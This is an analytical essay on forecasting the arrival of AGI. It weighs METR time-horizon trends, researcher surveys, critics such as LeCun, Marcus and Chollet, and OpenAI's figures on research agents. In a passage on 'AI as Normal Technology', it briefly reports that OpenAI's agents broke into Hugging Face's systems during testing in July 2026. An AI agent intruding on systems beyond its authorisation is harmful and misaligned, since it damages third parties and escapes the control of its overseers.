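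One such obstacle is that AI systems learn little on the job. An engineer is more useful in her second year than in her first because she has learned how the firm, its customers and its machines behave. An AI system starts each task with what it learned in training and any notes it has kept. Alexander thinks these notes might not make up for the lack of real memory. Hassabis and Kokotajlo agree that AI systems lack the ability to learn on the job, but both expect AGI soon, so the disagreement is over how long that ability will take to add.

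Alexander argues that today's AI systems may be unsuited to some jobs in ways that their more obvious faults conceal, and the effect of these unnoticed weaknesses is harder to estimate. If a system loses track of its work after two days, its developers can't see what it would get wrong in its third month. He also thinks AI may be harder to improve at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there are fewer examples of the best people's work to train on. He expects computing power to become scarce in about 2028, which could slow progress if better methods turn out to have depended on more chips.

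For most jobs, AI systems also have to become more reliable. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. The models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

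Those would be impressive results, but they would still fall well short of AGI. Mertens and colleagues count work as successful if it is of minimally sufficient quality, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform most professionals. Mistakes also accumulate over a long project. Suppose a project consists of twenty such tasks in a row, and one failure spoils the whole. A system that succeeds 88% of the time would then finish 8% of its projects, and one that succeeds 97% of the time would finish 54%. (This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody catches them. A system that checked its own work would do better.)

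Mertens and colleagues also found that the models improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. That fits a slow arrival of AGI better than an abrupt one. But their 2030 figures extend a past trend, and will be too low if AI speeds up AI research as much as Lifland and his co-authors expect.

Physical work delays AGI only under definitions that include it, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and Metaculus's definition. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 expected machines to be able to replace surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later than respondents in 2016 had, but they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers sooner.

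Some things can be learned only by trying them and waiting for the result. A drug company has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however fast its AI system works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar delay in AI research, where it can take a long time to learn whether a new method has improved a model. Researchers also have to work towards goals that nobody has stated clearly, which is harder to automate than a task with a right answer.

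If these delays persist, automating AI research will speed it up by less than the short timelines assume. The report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to only 18% when they assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on projects lasting a month.

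AI Impacts' respondents also doubted that there would be a sudden take-off. In 2023 their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. People who expect such a long delay even after AI can do every task are unlikely to think that partly automated research will bring AGI by 2027.

### Who answered, and when

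In December 2024 AI Impacts sent researchers 19,874 survey invitations and got 2,052 replies, Portfolio reports. The response rate was about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. A forum reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted the value of such surveys because researchers who aren't worried about AI might never have opened the invitation.

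Grace replies to objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", she paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Another large survey of AI researchers, which used similar recruitment methods, had a response rate of 4%.

These points mostly concern the survey's questions about human extinction. The clearest known bias in its forecast dates makes them later than they should be. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would probably have given earlier dates. She still treats the forecasts as rough guesses, because researchers' answers vary so much with the wording of the questions.

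The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. A survey with more company researchers would therefore probably give earlier dates. It is less clear whether those dates would be more accurate, because company researchers know more about unreleased systems but often have a financial interest in those systems' success.

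A bigger weakness is that the answers are old. AI Impacts published its latest responses more than 18 months after collecting them. The Metaculus figures from February and the panel's forecasts from spring 2026 predate METR's 5 November report that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Over the past 18 months, superforecasters and AI experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

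New answers would therefore probably be earlier, but not necessarily by much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its question about AI's importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart, during a period of rapid progress. On the ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast.

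Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those polled, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

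That is much earlier than AI Impacts' 2042, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Cybernews set a lower bar for AGI and asked far fewer people. Also, 52.4% of its respondents said that AGI would still take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least a sixth of them must believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years.

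## The view that present methods will not get there, or that the question is badly posed

About half of the researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 thought that AGI would still take a fundamental breakthrough. Some well-known critics go further and doubt that the forecasts make sense. They make three claims that commentators often treat as one: that language models lack something essential, that no single threshold marks the arrival of AGI, and that companies use the term mainly for promotion. The claims are independent, so a researcher who thinks language models will not lead to AGI may still regard AGI as a clear goal.

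### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a world model, which would let a system predict the results of its actions. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models with a method that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word.

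LeCun supports this with a calculation given in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of 30 November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, or about 60 to 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 trillion bytes.

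text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By LeCun's rounded figures, a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, about 100 terabytes each. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The sums are right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye takes in each second repeats the second before, and people born blind grow up with ordinary intelligence. AI companies also now train their models on more than text, including images and problems whose answers a computer can check, so LeCun could be right about the limits of text and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

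On 12 October he also made a claim that later events could test, telling reporters that current AI mainly combines and repeats existing human knowledge, according to 서울신문's *지미 리 “소버린 AI 핵심은 ‘모델’ 아닌 ‘운영’* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the code the next day, though mathematicians cannot yet follow the argument. Until recently, some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

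This is hard to describe as repeating what people already knew. It may be combining earlier ideas, since Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of an older one. But mathematicians also build their proofs from earlier ideas, so if combining them can settle the Riemann Hypothesis, it isn't much of a limit. Aaronson (2026) mocks a cruder version of the view in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 label for language models that implies they only string likely words together.

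LeCun answered on 22 November by pointing to what AI still can't do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is still no level-5 self-driving car (one that can drive anywhere a person could), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training". One reader replied that the 17-year-old already has 17 years of training. LeCun's own figures support this reply, since he calculates that a child takes in 100 terabytes of data before turning five.

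None of the readers NDTV quotes disputed his point about robots. That point counts against an early date for HLMI, but much less against an early date for AGI if AGI is defined to exclude physical work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable because they reproduce patterns from their training data instead of reasoning by rules. He wants to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, shares part of this concern. The panel writes in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025), that language models reason plausibly but with no guarantee of being correct. The society also surveyed researchers, and 61.8% of those who answered its questions on reasoning thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least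 half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning.

The Riemann proof gives Marcus some support. Claude and Alpöge produced 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians trust them because Lean, a symbolic program, checked them all. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But a checker can only reject bad steps, so Claude and Alpöge still had to find valid ones.

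Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) denies that it means AGI has arrived, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and, Marcus thinks, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, likewise says that he steered the two of them to the right setting, though Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus's argument works well against Elon Musk's claim that the proof showed superintelligence was here. It is weaker against people who expect AGI in 2028, since they don't claim that AI can already work without guidance. Both sides could learn more from how much human help the next result of this size takes.

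They could also learn from whether the ability carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that it may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that AI that settles the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods should work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making better AI. These two views are compatible, because a computer can check a proof within hours, but nobody can repeat a wedding thousands of times to find the best plan.

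François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that current models deal poorly with new problems. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how unfamiliar the tasks are. On this view, a high score on a familiar kind of test is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get one by training on enough similar examples. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in an unfamiliar game-like environment where it must work out the rules and the goal.

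People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The best score by a leading model at release was 0.5%, which looked like strong evidence for his view. But the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

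Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. That harness had features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model, while the lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Most of Astra's failures with the standard harness therefore seem to have come from poor handling of information, which engineers could fix without a new kind of AI.

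The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and by Chollet's definition nobody could tell from the score without also knowing how much practice on similar games went into it. But anyone who took the March result to mean that language models can't cope with new problems should have changed their mind by September.

### The AAAI survey

Writers who think present methods will not produce AGI often cite the AAAI's 2025 survey, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Fortune (2025) reported that a majority of academics in the field appeared to agree with LeCun.

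The survey question was broader than many reports of it suggested. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers had doubts about scaling up large language models, but the survey asked about current AI approaches in general. The 76% also probably comes from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world).

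Most respondents (67%) gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research lab. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

The respondents rated how likely scaling was to succeed and gave no date for AGI, so the result conflicts less directly with a short timeline than it seems to. A respondent could have expected scaling to fail and a better method to be found within three years. According to The Decoder, the panel's list of what current systems lacked included long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. Hassabis names two of these gaps and still expects AGI by 2029.

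Later results can't easily show whether the 76% were right. "Current approaches" meant those of late 2024 or early 2025, when reasoning models were new. Astra uses much more computing power than those models, but developers have also changed their training methods and the tools they give models. If such a system reached AGI, some respondents could fairly say that this had taken more than scaling.

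### Whether there is a threshold to forecast

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, even if it keeps improving, will change society over decades, much as electricity, the car and the internet did. They do not think the effects would arrive suddenly at any level of ability.

Their reason is that a technology has to pass through several stages. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these with legal research. A better language model is an invention, turning it into a tool that finds relevant cases is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan divides diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation. In software, for example, some people already build simple apps with AI, but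 software made for each person is still to come.

Each stage takes time for a different reason. Narayanan stresses that a test of a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A legal research tool that invents one precedent in fifty would score 98%, but a lawyer who relied on it could lose a case. Once the tool works, a firm still has to pay for it, train its staff and satisfy its clients and insurers. O'Reilly says that economic, social and infrastructure limits like these set the pace. Adaptation comes last because people have to reorganise their work. A firm that bills by the hour needs another way to charge once the research takes minutes.

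If they are right, AI's abilities should run well ahead of its economic effects, and 2026 has looked roughly like that. Marcus asks in his subtitle why the Riemann proof "isn't immediately rescuing the market". Mother Jones notes that AI's effects are sometimes harder to find in data on real-world use than in test results. But most people with short timelines also expect the largest effects to come after AGI, so slow effects before AGI don't help decide between the two views.

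Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay, notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted has not materialised. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about life after AGI, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

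The most serious problem for their account is that some uses of AI don't depend on diffusion. An AI company can use its own new model as soon as it works. Many OpenAI employees now use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Mother Jones. Accidents can also happen before customers use a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may well be so but doesn't count against the essay's argument.

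A separate objection is that AGI isn't a coherent goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what evolution prepared them for and don't notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer. Musk and Hassabis reply that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that people have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

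Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that every well-known one fails at least one of these tests. They list OpenAI's definition twice, once attributing it to Morris and colleagues, and find a different fault each time. They reject definitions that use people as the standard, because human ability isn't general. This is an objection to the word "general" more than to the forecasts. AI could outperform most professionals, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires, whether or not those professionals have general intelligence.

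Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and can fill gaps in human skill. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and forecasters could predict a date for it as easily as for AGI.

### AGI as promotion

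Fortune observed in March 2025 that predictions of AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, writes of an "AGI mythology" and argues that the US government has done the most to enable the AI race, through investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation.

Many researchers also seem not to treat AGI as their main goal. Van der Weij points out that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. This doesn't mean they think the concept is useless, since a researcher could rank safety first because she takes AGI seriously.

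If promotion were the main source of short timelines, people with nothing to sell would expect AGI much later than the companies do. Some do, including most of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys. But the AI Futures Project sells no AI, and its forecasts are at least as early as those of most company leaders. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access and some of its staff have close social ties to people who work there. Sceptics can have commercial interests too, as LeCun does in AMI Labs.

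The timing of the Riemann announcement doesn't look like promotion either. Alpöge made it the day after Anthropic went public and, according to Marcus, just after trading had closed for the week. A company that wanted to raise its share price would more likely have announced it before the share sale, although securities rules or the state of the proof could also explain the delay.

It is easier to show that promotion has damaged the evidence. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted from METR's report could have helped competitors. That may be true, but investors and the public still can't check the report's conclusion. That is a reason to give a company's forecast less weight, but not to conclude that it is false.

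### If AI automated most AI research

Suppose AI took over most AI research in 2027, as Lifland and his co-authors expect. LeCun could still be right that language models lack a world model, but automated researchers could work on building one. How soon they succeeded would depend partly on whether a system can learn to act in the physical world from simulations. The AAAI panel, which thinks watching video isn't enough, leaves this question open. If the system had to learn on real robots in real time, the problem LeCun describes could still delay any version of AGI that includes physical work.

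Marcus's argument would be weakened more, because a system that ran research projects for months without guidance would have to be fairly reliable. He could still be right if other programs could catch mistakes in research, as Lean does in proofs. Chollet's argument would also be weakened, since research consists largely of problems that nobody has solved before. His remaining defence would be that the system tried millions of variations and kept whatever raised a score. Researchers could test that by counting how many experiments the system needed for each discovery.

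Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion would still hold for hospitals, courts and most other workplaces, at least for a while. It would be harder to argue that no threshold matters, because automating AI research would be a threshold that mattered if it made progress much faster. Goldfeder and colleagues could still object to the word "general", but their objection would have little bearing on what happened next. The complaint that forecasts serve as promotion would also still apply, since a forecast can help a company raise money and still be right.

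## Whether measured trends extend to general ability

Any forecast of automated AI research in 2027 depends on extending a measured trend beyond the data, most often METR's series of time horizons. The forecast can fail if the trend does not continue, or if AI systems keep improving at the kind of task METR chose but improve more slowly at most other work. The trend has held up well so far, but it is much less clear how far it applies to ordinary jobs.

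### How METR measures a time horizon

A single test can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers then replace it with a harder test whose scores aren't on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

The researchers, most of them at METR, ask people with relevant expertise to do each task, and use the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody succeeds, they estimate the time. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from single steps of software work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

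METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model plus software that lets it run commands, and scores each attempt. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simple form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is 4 hours, and it would succeed at 64-hour tasks 20% of the time.

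An agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task in much less time than a person would, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 16 hours. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, thinks people read too much into the graph.

How long a task takes humans was a good predictor of whether AI agents could complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of the paper, suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

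| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

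METR has changed its set of tasks since the first of these measurements, so values far apart in the table are only roughly comparable. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR recalculated the series with more tasks and found a doubling time of about three or four months for recent models, depending on the starting year (METR, 2026). News reports on METR's latest results, from November, put it at 3.6 months. Four months is therefore a fair, slightly cautious round figure for the recent doubling time.

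That pace doesn't depend much on exactly how long the human testers took. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift extrapolated dates by about five months at the recent pace.

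ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find where an agent's curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. It had increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

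Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set used to test Claude Opus 4.6 included 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. One more success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, so two models of very different ability could easily get the same score. This is why METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

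METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times between February and September, or once every four months. This is only a rough check, because the February and September values come from different sets of tasks, but it gives no sign that the trend has broken. Kinniment and colleagues also say in their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

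### From twelve hours to a working month

A common next step is to ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

3.8 × 4 months ≈ 15 months, or May 2027

3.8 × 7 months ≈ 27 months, or May 2028

The choice of doubling time moves the date by a year, more than the uncertainty about the starting point does. With a four-month doubling time, the date moves from May to October 2027 if the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. It remains May 2027 if the starting point is instead 40 hours in September 2026.

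The 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon, because few employers would assign a month's work with an even chance of failure. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. From a slightly more cautious 3 hours in March 2026, it would have to double 5.8 times to reach a month of work. At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months, to February 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 41 months, to August 2029. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore delays the month-long horizon by nine months at the faster pace and fifteen at the slower one.

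All of these dates assume that each doubling is as hard as the last. Cotra gives a reason the later ones may be easier. Two people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into pieces, and a project that takes several years nearly always has to be divided. If long projects are mostly made up of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make steady progress on a project of any size, with other agents planning and assigning the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and then the horizon would rise sharply after a certain point.

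Even an AI with a time horizon of a month would not be AGI. Bloom and colleagues predicted in 2025 only that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if their results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts complained that readers dropped the condition and took the prediction to mean AGI in five years.

### From the benchmark to the job

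METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are unambiguous, no task depends on earlier conversations with colleagues, and the agent never has to negotiate with anyone. The researchers scored the tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale and found much the same trend among the messier ones. However, Second Thoughts points out that the average score was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the result provides little evidence about work of that kind.

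Work can also pass an automatic check and still not be good enough to use. The SWE-bench benchmark uses automated tests to check whether models have fixed real software bugs. When maintainers of such software reviewed changes that had passed, they rejected half of them for poor code or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

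OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents do at real work. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of research tasks that agents finish on their own, shown in the top two rows of the table. The other two rows are a rough calculation, made by drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates.

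| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The bottom row could easily be wrong, because two points are very few for a curve and the 80% values lie far outside them. In these estimates, the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the horizon at 80% hardly moved.

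Naam, a technology writer, reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's fuller data. He found that the company's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart. He estimates that it is now 16 minutes, after raising the reported figure to allow for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. This figure matches the table partly by luck, since the table makes no such allowance. For Google, which has published a similar chart covering a single period, he estimates 9 minutes.

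He compares these figures with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one can estimate a newer model's horizon from its index score. The estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and 6 hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month. It would get there in November 2029 if each doubling took four months, and in March 2032 if each took seven.

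Much of the gap probably comes from measuring human working time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's figures concern work its own staff would otherwise do. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If specialists are ten times as fast, the benchmarks still overstate OpenAI's horizon by a factor of 3.3, or seven months of progress at the recent pace. Naam considers this remaining discrepancy large, but it would make little difference to a forecast for 2030.

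The slow growth at 80% is harder to dismiss, but the tasks may have changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may give agents different work as the models improve. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching runs, 29% at building environments to train and test models in, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If staff gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code in the spring, then one part monitoring to three parts serving code in the autumn, the overall success rate would fall from 52% to 38.5% with no change in the agents.

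Some failures may also have nothing to do with a task's length. METR's curve assumes that an agent nearly always succeeds if the task is short enough. But if agents fail one real task in five because they lack context or judgment, their success rate can't exceed 80% however short the task is, even if their horizon on everything else doubles every four months. That would fit OpenAI's figures quite well. Forecasters then couldn't predict when the failures will stop by extending the trend in length.

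How much this matters depends on who has to check the work. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. If results are quick to check, a researcher can throw away half of them and still get more done, so the 50% horizon may be a fair guide to how much AI helps with AI research. But a hospital that wants to replace a clerk can't throw away half of the AI's results. The slow-moving 80% figure is more relevant to AGI, at least under definitions that require AI to match or outperform professionals.

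### Whether other abilities are keeping up

Part of the case for short timelines is that progress has sped up, as it did on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study of April 2026. Of the eight curves that Epoch AI tried on those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. This fit suggests a single speed-up in 2024, followed by faster but steady progress. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, progress keeps accelerating because each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Epoch AI couldn't rule out continuing acceleration, because several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines.

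The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't trained their models to work within these limits. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. But WeirdML tests programming too, so its result suggests the faster progress may not extend even to all kinds of coding.

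Epoch AI warns that its three faster measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The doubled pace that METR found inside Anthropic has the same weakness. The company's index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's November update includes some tasks of the other kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results. The tests also matter for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because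 the group's date for SAR depends on research taste, which includes deciding what to measure.

These results describe one moment, though, and models that fail such a test in November 2026 might pass it a year later. Nobody has yet measured models' judgment repeatedly over several years, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to all of these comparisons. Saying that AI is improving faster than before requires a scale on which every step is the same size, like degrees on a thermometer, and he argues that no such scale exists for ability. On METR's chart, for example, a horizon that doubles every four months is a steepening curve when plotted in hours but a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI followed convention and used the logarithm, but nothing about ability makes a step from one hour to two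 equal to a step from 100 hours to 200. The objection matters less for forecasts of definite events. A forecaster can predict when agents will finish month-long tasks 80% of the time without settling how much more able they will be by then.

### Why easily scored tasks can mislead in either direction

Tasks that a computer can check are easier to train models on and more convenient to use in benchmarks. Benchmarks built from these tasks therefore measure AI where companies have put the most effort, and probably overstate progress elsewhere. They also leave out the parts of a job that involve deciding what to do and judging whether the result is good.

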